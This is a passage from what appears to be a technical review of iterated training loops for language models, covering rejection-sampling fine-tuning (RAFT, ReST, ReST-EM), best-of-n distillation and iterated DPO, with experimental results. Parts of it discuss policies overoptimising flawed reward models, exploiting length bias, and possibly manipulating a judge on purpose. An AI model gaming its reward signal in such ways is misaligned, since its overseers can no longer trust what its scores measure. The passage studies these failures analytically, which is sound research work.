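The clearest demonstration of collapse is a simulation without a language model, in which the "answer" is a point in ten dimensions and quality peaks at one location. The judge is a small network with two layers of 32 units that trains on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 iterations, standard training approached the peak and then drifted away, while training with the simplified term reached it. Collapse mostly disappeared when the judge had 256 units per layer. With the small judge, keeping the 500 most recent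 samples did not reliably help, but keeping every sample brought standard training close to the peak.

In their language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations with one prompt each. In each iteration, the policy generated eight answers of at most 32 tokens and trained on the one with the highest selection score. A simulated rater compared that answer with a reference answer, and the judge was trained on the resulting label. Standard training used only the judge's score for selection. One corrected version added the simplified steering term, calculated with the rater's true preferences. The other, called *lookahead*, estimated the judge's error from how the latest update had changed its scores.

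Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of untied comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first correction has an advantage it would not have in practice. It consults the simulated rater about all eight candidates, while standard training gets only one label per prompt. Some of its lead may therefore come from the extra labels rather than from anticipating the judge's retraining.

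Developers could use only the lookahead correction, and the evidence for it is thin. It won only 30% of the 817 comparisons, and nearly half were ties. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once. The result shows that the corrected policies did better on this test, but not that standard training had collapsed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the three policies scored within half a percentage point of each other.

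### When retraining repairs errors and when it entrenches them

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining mostly corrected the judge, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it could fail to do so. The two results are compatible because the judges differed in what they could learn and remember.

Suppose people like answers of about 200 words best, but the judge's score can only rise or fall in a straight line with length. While the policy writes 100-word answers, people prefer the longer ones, so the judge learns to score length highly and the policy overshoots to 400 words. In new comparisons, people prefer the shorter answers. A judge trained only on those comparisons scores shorter answers higher, and the policy goes back to writing short answers. Pooling the old and new comparisons flattens the line, which stops this back-and-forth, but the judge then gives every length the same score.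 The judge can learn that 200 words is best only if it can fit a curve and its training data still includes comparisons from both sides of that length.

The experiments mostly support this. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling comparisons, and keeping all samples nearly fixed the ten-dimensional example. Greater capacity helped in both. In the ten-dimensional case, either remedy was enough alone, so a developer with a small judge can make up for some of its weakness by keeping every comparison. Training the judge then takes more computation each round.

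The choice of which answers to label probably matters too, although neither study isolated its effect. Wolf and colleagues had the gold model compare two ordinary samples from the policy, so both overrated and underrated answers received labels. In the language-model experiment of Gauthier and colleagues, only the candidate selected for training received a label. If the judge wrongly gives an answer a low score, standard training never selects it, and no label directly corrects the mistake. Many sample, rank and retrain loops could have this problem, because labelling only the top-ranked answers looks like an efficient use of raters' time. Labelling a few randomly chosen rejected answers as well would be an easy precaution.

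Correcting the judge may also come too late to help the policy. The runs that continued from an overoptimised policy did not recover, even though they got a new judge every round. Retraining the judge corrects the scores, but the policy must still be varied enough to produce the answers that the new judge scores highly.

The evidence for repair is stronger than the evidence for entrenchment. Wolf and colleagues measured true reward directly in a language model, over several runs and four rounds. Collapse is well documented only in small artificial problems, where the judge was deliberately made too weak or forgot its earlier data. Real judges may have similar limits, since no reward model fully represents what people want.

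### What simulated people leave out

A gold model is only a reward model, and it can be wrong too. In the riddle about holes and water, it scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the simulation captures the judge's failure to match the labels, but not the labels' failure to match what people want. A human rater may prefer an answer that merely looks right, and retraining the judge on such labels makes it reproduce that mistake more accurately.

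Random mistakes are less of a concern. Aouad and colleagues repeated some of their runs with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, and the peak still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way. Mistakes that raters share would not average out like this. A single gold model also does not represent people who disagree with each other, so these simulations cannot show whether a minority's preferred answers survive.

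The loops also used small policies, of 410 million and about 1 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one of 1.2 billion, which is reassuring but covers only two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that can. Today's leading models are far more capable than those in these experiments.

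These studies provide little evidence about narrowing either, because the average gold score does not reward variety. In Gauthier and colleagues' language-model experiment, the simulated rater even favoured narrow output. It scored an answer by how probable each token was under a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, so an answer's "true quality" was how typical it was of that model.

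## Experiments that retrain on the top-ranked samples

The simplest loops discard every losing answer and train the policy to imitate the winners. Experiments with these loops train a real network, which has to learn from a few thousand winners what the judge was selecting for. Proofs and simulations mostly leave this step out. The experiments are expensive, so most results come from single runs on one or two models, and small differences between settings mean little.

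### RAFT: one winner per prompt

Dong and colleagues called their loop RAFT, for reward-ranked fine-tuning. They first trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on the chosen answers in a public dataset of conversations, and used the result as the starting policy. In each round, the policy generated 8, 16 or 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. They kept the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest, then trained the policy on those 2,048 answers for two passes. The next round used the updated policy and a new batch of prompts. They ended a run once the score had stayed at about the same level for three rounds.

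This took 15 to 18 rounds with eight answers per prompt, and 10 to 12 with 16 or 32 answers. At a sampling temperature of 0.85, the average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with eight answers, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. The dataset's chosen answers scored 1.87, and a policy trained with PPO scored 2.08. RAFT runs took five to seven hours, and the fastest PPO run took nearly nine.

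Human raters mostly agreed with the reward model. On 100 prompts, they preferred a RAFT policy to this PPO policy 66 times, preferred the PPO policy 14 times, and rated the two as tied 20 times. When the PPO policy had a weaker KL penalty, raters preferred RAFT 44 times and PPO 32 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

The next table compares what the starting model offered for imitation in the first round with what the policy had learned by the end.

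| Temperature | Answers per prompt | Score of the starting model's best answer | Score of one answer after training | Distinct two-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RAFT | – | – | 0.77 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 0.230 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 0.237 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 0.263 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 0.258 |

With exact retraining, the policy would match the starting model's best answers after one round and then surpass them, but the real policy was still below them after ten or more rounds. The gap is only approximate because the two score columns may cover different prompts, but it suggests that gains compound far more slowly in real loops than the formulas predict. One likely reason is that prompts rarely came up twice. Even 18 rounds use about 37,000 of the 82,000 available prompts, so the policy had to learn what winning answers have in common and apply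 it to prompts it had never trained on.

The share of distinct two-word sequences rose slightly at temperature 1.0 and fell at lower temperatures, so sampling temperature affected the variety of wording more than the number of candidates did. Adding a KL penalty barely changed this share. However, the test used only one answer to each of 4,608 prompts, so it would not detect a policy that gives nearly the same answer each time a prompt is repeated.

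### ReST: a rising threshold

Sampling takes a lot of compute, and RAFT trains on each batch of top-ranked samples only once before it draws another. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) reuses each batch for several rounds of training. In the *Grow* step, the policy translates every source sentence many times, and the results are added to the original human translations. In the *Improve* step, the policy trains only on translations that a reward model scores above a threshold. Further Improve steps raise the threshold, from 0.7 up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and continue training on the smaller, higher-scoring set that remains.

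If the threshold is at least the policy's current average score, every translation that passes is above average, so a policy that reproduces the filtered data must improve. Raising the threshold repeats the effect without new samples.

The policies were small translation networks. For German to English, each Grow step produced 100 candidates per sentence, or about 16 million candidates. The average reward started at 70.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on the unfiltered batch raised it to 71.9, and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. On a dataset of English web text translated into Chinese, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points. PPO with a similar amount of German data reached 71.6, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST left BLEU unchanged.

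Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that ReST did best in human ratings with a single Grow step (one round of sampling), even though a second step raised the reward further. Raters still scored every ReST variant above the starting model. The researchers had kept the reward model fixed, and it had flaws. For example, it sometimes gave a translation a higher score when the sentence was repeated. Simulations with a gold reward model show the same overoptimisation, but here it appeared with human raters and after only two rounds of sampling.

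The trained policies still produced translations of the same sentence that differed in reward. With fewer than ten candidates per sentence, best-of-n sampling from the strongest ReST policy matched best-of-200 sampling from the starting model, and its reward continued to improve with more candidates. These results do not show how much the translations differed in meaning.

Gulcehre and colleagues kept the human translations in the training data to stop the policy from drifting too far. This gives variety limited protection, because there was only one human translation for every hundred sampled ones, and it also had to pass the threshold. The guarantee that Ferbach and colleagues proved for original data requires that such data make up a fixed share of the training set and that no judge has filtered it.

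### ReST-EM: problems with checkable answers

When a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, raising the threshold has no effect. Singh and colleagues therefore simplified the method to one filter per round. They called it ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between inferring hidden data and refitting a model to them. They used Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. They sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, and kept at most ten correct answers per problem for training. Each round started training from the base model again.

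On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest, with most of the gain coming in the first round. The largest model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, most of the gain also came in the first round, but the second made test results worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily on both datasets, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to a small set of problems. APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH.

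They also tested whether several rounds work better than one large one. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%, compared with 41.9% for three ordinary rounds with the same total number of samples. The difference is small, and such runs can be noisy. In a related test, training on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than training on 2,000. Under the pass/fail argument, exact retraining would give no gain after the first round, so any later gains must come from what the network failed to learn the first time.

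The trained model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested, and its lead was typically largest at k = 1. When each model answered every question 64 times and the most common answer counted, accuracy was 48.8% for the trained model and 44.0% for the base model. Three rounds of training on top-ranked samples therefore did not reduce the policy's ability to find a solution within many attempts. Both tests can miss a loss of alternative correct solutions, because pass@k requires only one correct solution and voting favors answers that agree.

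A model can also train on top-ranked samples from another model. A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the largest PaLM 2 model's solutions than from its own. Dong and colleagues found the same with GPT-Neo-2.7B, whose score rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when it trained on its own top-ranked samples and to 0.74 when it trained on LLaMA-7B's. The quality of the samples can matter more than whether they come from the model being trained.

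### Why fresh samples go further

If a developer has only one model, its latest version is usually the best source of candidates. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, ran ten rounds with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. In each round, they generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and trained the model on the top-ranked answer to each. They sampled from the current model because they found this "far more sample-efficient" than always sampling from the starting one.

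If retraining exactly reproduces the distribution of selected samples, the candidate counts from each round multiply, so two rounds of best-of-32 have the effect of best-of-1,024. Drawing more candidates within one round is less efficient. Dong and colleagues show that when scores are bounded, the maximum gain of best-of-n over an average answer grows with √(log n). Going from 16 to 32 candidates doubles the sampling compute but raises that maximum by only 12%.

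Real policies only partly learn to imitate the winners, but resampling still helps because training on a fixed set of winners gains less as the policy catches up with them. Suppose the winners initially score one point above the policy's average and each round closes a fifth of the gap. Ten rounds of training on winners from the starting model then raise the average by 0.89 points. If each round instead uses winners from the latest policy, and they keep their one-point lead, ten rounds raise it by 2 points. In practice the gains eventually stop, as they did in RAFT, either because the candidates become too similar or because the network cannot learn the remaining differences.

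As the reward rose over the rounds, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense question answering improved and then declined. This loss of earlier abilities is the "alignment tax" of the title. Lin and colleagues compared several remedies, including early stopping and penalties on changes to the weights. Averaging the weights of the models before and after preference training nearly always gave the best balance between reward and retained abilities. On two of three kinds of task, it did better than mixing pre-training text into the training data. To test several of these remedies, Lin and colleagues first ran the loop until the reward levelled off, then trained the starting model again on the top-ranked samples from all the rounds. A developer can therefore use the loop to produce a dataset, even if they discard the policy that generated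 it.

### Training a model to match its own best-of-n

A policy that reproduces the best-of-n distribution needs only one generation per user request and no judge. RAFT approaches this indirectly, by imitating a sample of winners. BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, makes it the explicit objective:

$$\min_\pi \;\; (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi\big) + w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}\big)$$

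where π⁽ⁿ⁾ is the best-of-n distribution. The first term is large when the policy rarely gives answers that best-of-n would give, and minimising it is the same as supervised training on winners. The second term is large when the policy gives answers that best-of-n would almost never give. To reduce it, training needs the policy's own answers, including the bad ones, and an estimate of how each ranks among the starting model's answers.

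Sessa and colleagues compared three values of w, which sets the weights of the two terms, on news summarisation with n = 8. Equal weights reduced both divergences, and the policy's answers ranked about as high as with the second term alone. Imitating winners alone produced lower-ranked answers. Training on winners makes the policy produce similar answers more often, but it takes many winners to make a bad behaviour rare.

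The practical version of BOND needs three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from an *anchor*, a slowly updated average of recent policies. The policy is trained to imitate the better of the two anchor answers. Its own answer receives a reward of −log 16 if it is worse than both, and zero otherwise. The ideal reward is log u, where u is the share of the anchor's answers that score no higher, and the value −log 16 makes the expected reward match this ideal for a median answer. Such an answer is worse than both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −¼ log 16 = log ½. An answer at the 10th percentile gets −2.25 on average, against an ideal of −2.30. The approximation fails mainly for the very worst answers, because their ideal reward has no lower limit.

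With Gemma 7B, an open Google model, this version reached higher rewards at a given KL divergence than standard policy-gradient training did at any of four KL weights. It also kept moving away from the starting model at a steady rate, because the anchor moves with the policy. The developer therefore has to decide when to stop training instead of choosing a KL weight in advance. Sessa and colleagues did not measure how much variety the policy's outputs lost in these comparisons.

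BoNBoN, a method that Gui and colleagues published in 2024, has the same aim. According to Sessa and colleagues, it combines supervised training on the best answer with DPO on pairs of the best and worst answers. The best-of-n formula fixes how strongly the policy should separate such a pair. For an answer at percentile u, exact best-of-n adds log n + (n − 1) log u to the log-probability. Averaged over draws, the best of n answers should therefore gain on the worst by

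$$(n-1)\Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\Big)$$

nats, which is 5.5 for n = 4. The worst answer thus provides a training signal that RAFT throws away.

### What the losing answers add

Reinforcement learning with a checker seems to differ from imitating winners because it uses wrong answers too. With rewards of 1 and 0, though, the basic policy gradient is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

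and every wrong answer drops out, since its reward is zero. Training on all the correct answers gives the same gradient, as long as the policy samples again after every update. The methods diverge when the sampled answers go out of date, or when an algorithm such as GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which makes the wrong answers count against themselves.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found RAFT competitive with GRPO and PPO on reasoning problems. In its tests, GRPO's main advantage came from dropping prompts for which every sampled answer is wrong, not from rescaling rewards. A plausible reason is that if wrong answers carry a negative reward, these prompts push the policy away from the answers it sampled without pointing to a better one. RAFT gets the same benefit automatically, because a prompt with no correct answers contributes no training data. The paper also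 proposes Reinforce-Rej, a simple policy-gradient method that drops prompts whose answers are all wrong or all correct. This made training more stable and achieved its gains with less KL divergence.

Dropping the all-correct prompts also helps preserve variety. Training on the top-ranked answers to a problem that the policy always solves can't raise accuracy, but random drift between the policy's methods still lowers entropy on average. In GRPO, every answer to such a problem earns the group's average reward, so the problem doesn't change the policy.

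Training on wrong answers as well can keep the model from losing correct answers that the sample missed. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong answer 40%. A sampled group contains the first correct answer and the wrong one equally often, but not the second correct answer. Imitating only the correct samples raises the probability of the first answer and lowers the other two. If training instead subtracts the group's average reward, a small step moves probability from the wrong answer to the first correct one and leaves the second at 20%. This protection is only partial, because GRPO also favours the more common correct answer over time, as Lochab and colleagues showed.

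*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model of reasoning steps, where the updates of both RAFT and PPO widen existing probability gaps between valid lines of reasoning. One of its remedies is to discard any winning sample whose probability is already above roughly 1/M, where M is the number of valid solutions to the problem. If the updates are small enough, every valid solution ends up with a probability of nearly 1/M. In practice, developers seldom know M, so they would have to guess the cutoff.

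### Drift towards easy prompts

A loop that keeps every correct answer also changes the mix of problems the policy trains on. Suppose a third of the problems are easy, a third medium and a third hard, with success rates of 90%, 50% and 5%, and the policy samples 32 answers to each problem. The table shows the resulting mix under different limits on how many correct answers are kept per problem.

| Limit per problem | Easy | Medium | Hard |
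|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 34% | 3% |
| 10 | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| 4 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 29% |

This loss of hard cases is called *tail narrowing* and is a form of narrowing across prompts. In the example, about 19% of the hard problems yield no correct answer, so no limit can raise the hard problems' share to a third.

The limit also changes what training optimises. If w is the success rate on a problem, then at the start of each round, keeping all correct answers pushes the policy in the direction that increases the average of w, while taking the same number from every problem pushes it in the direction that increases the average of log w. Going from 5% to 10% on a hard problem counts a tenth as much as going from 50% to 100% on another when the average of w is the objective, but equally when it is the average of log w.

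Singh and colleagues set their limit of ten for this reason. The trained model improved at every level of difficulty, with the largest gains on problems that the base model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This is reassuring, but they did not run the loop without the limit, so it is unclear how much the limit contributed. The limit also did nothing for the roughly 2,500 of the 7,500 MATH questions for which the model produced no correct answer.

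A strict limit of one solution per problem protects variety across problems by giving hard problems nearly their full share of the training data. However, the policy then trains on only one way to solve each problem in a given round, which makes it easier to lose variety among the solutions to each problem.

A developer can instead draw more samples for hard problems. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) attributes the drift to giving every prompt the same number of draws. A problem with a 5% success rate needs 20 draws on average for one correct answer, while an easy problem needs little more than one draw. *Re-ReST* (2024) makes use of failed answers. It samples three answers per task, passes the failures and feedback from the environment to a second model, and keeps the revised answers that succeed.

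Filtering by difficulty takes less compute, but doesn't return hard problems to training. *ReST-RL* (2025) selects prompts for GRPO by dropping those whose sampled answers all score about the same and those whose answers never score well. With pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards is √(w(1 − w)), where w is the fraction of answers that pass, so a cutoff of 0.3 would remove problems that the policy solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Training then concentrates on problems of medium difficulty.

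Graded scores cause the same drift if one threshold applies to every prompt. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that harder sentences may then have no training data. They tried keeping a fixed top percentage of the candidates for each sentence instead, and the results were generally similar. But they compared average rewards, which would barely change if the model did worse on a small number of hard sentences. RAFT avoids the imbalance because it keeps exactly one winner per prompt. The winner for a hard prompt may still be a poor answer, though, and RAFT still trains the policy on it.

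Correct answers to hard problems are also less likely to come from sound reasoning. Suppose faulty reasoning reaches the right final answer in 2% of attempts. If sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, lucky guesses make up about 2% of the correct answers. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, they make up half. Singh and colleagues had a similar problem when they showed the model the correct answer and asked for a solution that leads to it, which produced many more solutions with the right answer and wrong reasoning. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains groups of cooperating models, deals with lucky guesses by first finding sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn high rewards. It then trains only on the best transcript that follows such a sequence. This requires enough attempts to tell a reliable method from a lucky one, which is difficult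 on hard problems because they produce the fewest successes.

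## Experiments that retrain on ranked pairs

Training on ranked pairs uses the losing answers that rejection-sampling fine-tuning throws away, so the developer must choose which losing answer to pair with each winning one. Most of the experiments below use DPO and measure how often the policy wins comparisons after each round. These tests usually collect one answer per question, so they can show whether the loop is still improving the policy but not how much the policy's outputs have narrowed. Most results again come from single runs.

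### Turning samples into pairs

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, compared several rules for building pairs. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from a version of Llama-2-7B and scored them with a reward model. The simplest rule, *best against worst*, pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Their own method, RS-DPO, keeps every pair for which

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\Big) > \eta$$

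where r_i and r_j are the two scores, τ rescales the gap and η is a threshold. With τ = 1 and η = 0.85, the better answer must lead by more than 1.73 points.

Suppose a policy gives eight answers to the question about eggs and rice. The table shows their scores and how often each answer appears on either side of a pair under the gap rule.

| Answer | Score | Times chosen | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
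| A | 3.1 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2.6 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2.1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| H | −1.1 | 0 | 6 |

Pairing the best answer with the worst gives one pair, A over H. The gap rule gives 12 of the 28 possible pairs, and H is the rejected answer in six of those 12. E loses to A but beats H, so one pair pushes E's probability down and the other pushes it up. Raising η to 0.90 leaves eight pairs.

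The gap rule also changes the mix of prompts. At η = 0.85, Khaki and colleagues kept about 33,000 pairs from 10,300 prompts, an average of about three per prompt out of a possible 120. A prompt whose answers all score about the same supplies no pairs, so the policy trains mostly on prompts whose answers have widely varying scores.

On 300 AlpacaEval questions, the starting model won 60.2% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model. Training it to imitate only the winning answers left that figure unchanged, while training on the best answer against the worst raised it to 72.5%. RS-DPO reached between 73.8% and 79.7%, with the loosest threshold doing best. On a second dataset with the same reward model, the loosest threshold did worst, at 67.6%, and imitating the winners reached 71.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and none is adjusted for answer length. Including the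 losing answers clearly helped on one dataset, but the results do little to show how large the gap between paired answers should be.

Statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) chooses the answers before pairing them. Khaki and colleagues describe it as using rejection sampling to approximate draws from the optimal policy, then ranking the accepted answers in a tournament. To get such draws from the current policy's answers, one can keep each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its score and r_max is the highest score. With β = 1, A is always kept, C is kept 37% of the time and H 1.5%, and on average 2.5 of the eight answers remain. The pairs then mostly compare good answers with each other, much as they would after a successful round of training.

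Drawing more answers doesn't necessarily improve the pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 200 for two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. When they paired the best answer with the worst, performance fluctuated for one model and eventually declined for the other three. They then selected seven answers per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores nearest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table below shows some of the length-controlled win rates (%) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

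| Rejected answer | Chosen: μ | Chosen: μ + σ | Chosen: μ + 2σ | Chosen: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 37.7 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| μ − 2σ | 38.8 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| μ − σ | 31.3 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| μ | – | 36.0 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| μ + σ | – | – | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| μ + 2σ | – | – | – | 25.9 |

Replacing the lowest answer with one at μ − 2σ improved all four models by 0.7 to 5 points. Pairing the highest answer with the lowest gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers is probably so easy to recognise that the policy learns little from it about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 200 lies 2.7σ below the mean on average, and the worst of five only 1.2σ. To address the problem, Xiao and colleagues pair the best of all the answers with the worst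 of five. The problem hardly arises with only eight answers. In the eggs-and-rice example, μ − 2σ is about −1.2, and the nearest answer is H anyway.

West-of-N (Pace et al., 2024) uses best-against-worst pairs to train the reward model. An existing reward model ranks many sampled answers, and the top and bottom ones form a new training pair, which is more likely to be in the right order than a random pair. Suppose the model's random errors are as large as the real differences in quality, and both are normally distributed. The model then orders two random answers correctly 75% of the time, but the answers it ranks highest and lowest out of eight are in the right order about 96% of the time. Choosing the extremes reduces the effect of random errors but does not remove a consistent bias. If the first reward model overrates long answers, its top- and bottom-ranked answers will differ in length,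 and the next reward model will learn the same bias from data that looks cleaner.

### Results round by round

In iterated DPO, the developer samples from the latest policy, builds new pairs and trains again, usually with the latest policy as the new reference model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, did this with PairRM, a small outside model that compares two answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, had policies judge their own answers. Both used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers with reference answers. Because such judges favour long answers, the main figures are statistically corrected for length, with raw win rates in brackets.

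| Source of the labels | Starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 (24.5) | 34.0 (34.5) | 44.5 (50.6) |
| Policy, asked for a grade | Llama-3-8B-DPO | 18.2 (15.5) | 20.3 (21.3) | 21.8 (22.4) |
| Policy, asked for a grade | Zephyr-7B | 12.7 (10.7) | 15.4 (17.8) | 14.1 (17.9) |
| Policy's implicit reward | Llama-3-8B-DPO | 18.2 (15.5) | 25.1 (25.8) | 27.6 (31.0) |
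| Policy's implicit reward | Zephyr-7B | 12.7 (10.7) | 19.0 (17.7) | 20.7 (20.2) |
| Original pairs, reused | Zephyr-7B | 12.7 (10.7) | 13.4 (11.1) | 5.0 (5.5) |

With the outside judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained about ten points in each round. Its answers became 29% longer, and correcting for length removes roughly a quarter of the rise in its raw win rate. Two rounds are too few to show where the gains would level off.

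In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues first trained the policy to grade answers, then had it write new prompts, answer them and grade its own answers. In their experiment, Chen and colleagues skipped the grading training and asked the policy for a score from 0 to 5. The gains were small, and for Zephyr the length-controlled win rate fell in the second round while the raw win rate held steady. Chen and colleagues suspect that a six-point scale is too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good.

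Their own method, DICE, gets a finer score from DPO itself. DPO training makes some answers more likely than they were under the reference model, and the size of that change works as an *implicit reward*. In round t, DICE scores an answer by

$$r_t(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where |y| is the answer's length and α sets a length penalty. Here π₀ is a policy that has already had one round of ordinary DPO, and π₋₁ is the model before that. DICE pairs the best of 16 answers with the worst, then mixes in pairs from the original dataset.

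Without the length penalty and the old pairs, exact retraining would make this loop rather uninformative. The optimal policy for the first round's scores is

$$\pi_1 \;\propto\; \pi_0 \exp\Big(\frac{r_1}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_0 \cdot \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{-1}}$$

so π₁/π₀ is proportional to π₀/π₋₁, and the second round's judge ranks every answer exactly as the first round's did. Two rounds would then be equivalent to one round of ordinary DPO with a third of the original KL weight. The policy would follow the preferences it had already learned more closely, with the loss of variety that a small KL weight brings. Real training can gain more than this, because the policy applies those preferences to answers that were not in the original dataset.

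The length penalty was essential. Without it, the chosen answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues reduced the difference to 21 characters by setting α to make the lengths nearly equal. When they trained Zephyr for one round only on its own pairs, without the penalty, the raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 15.4%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%. With the penalty, the length-controlled rate reached 18.9%. Doubling the penalty produced very short answers and lowered that rate to 14.4%.

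When Chen and colleagues kept training on a fixed subset of Zephyr's original pairs (last row of the table), the second round left the policy far worse than at the start. The same treatment still improved Llama-3-8B-DPO slightly, so reusing pairs is not always harmful. DICE did better with both models, but Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

### Pairs with checkable answers

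*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang and colleagues, 2024) pairs correct answers with incorrect ones over several rounds and adds a supervised loss on the correct answer to the DPO loss. DPO alone can make correct answers less likely, and the added term discourages this.

In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) used this loss to train a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They trained separate models for three goals: fewer proof steps, more self-contained subproofs (modularity) and fewer named outside theorems (dependencies). A pair could rank a valid, improved proof above a failure, or a larger improvement above a smaller one. Each round also reused data from earlier rounds. The table gives the average improvement per theorem when the model had 16 attempts.

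| Goal | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| More modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Fewer dependencies | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |

All three models got worse after the second or third round, even though Ahuja and colleagues reused old data partly to allow steady improvement over many rounds. Lean rejects wrong proofs, so the decline can't come from a judge that accepts them. Ahuja and colleagues think the models had already learned the most common useful rewrites, which left later rounds with narrower and noisier examples. The models' rewrites may also have become too risky. For dependencies, the share of theorems with a valid proof fell from 75% before training to 37% after round three.

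In *MedAgentGym*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report a similar slowdown for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical programming tasks. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 of its own successful attempts, then ran two stages of DPO. Each DPO stage used about 4,300 pairs, each pairing the highest-scoring correct attempt at a task with the lowest-scoring incorrect one. Performance rose at every stage, but by less each time. They attribute this to having less left to explore as the remaining tasks get harder, but they did not test the explanation.

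The way they built pairs could produce the same pattern. A task yields a pair only if the policy succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. With eight attempts, the chance of this is 99% for a task the policy solves half the time, but only 34% for a task with a success rate of 5% or 95%. As training pushes success rates towards 100%, fewer tasks yield pairs to train on.

### Why later pairs can be better

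The grid from Xiao and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that improving the chosen answers helps even without widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers. With the gap fixed at 2σ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rises from 38.8% when the chosen answer is at μ to 43.7% at μ + σ and 47.8% at μ + 2σ. Two of the other three models show the same steady rise, while Mistral-7B-Instruct does best at μ + σ. A policy that improves between rounds raises both answers in much the same way, so its next set of pairs is more useful for training even if the gap is no larger.

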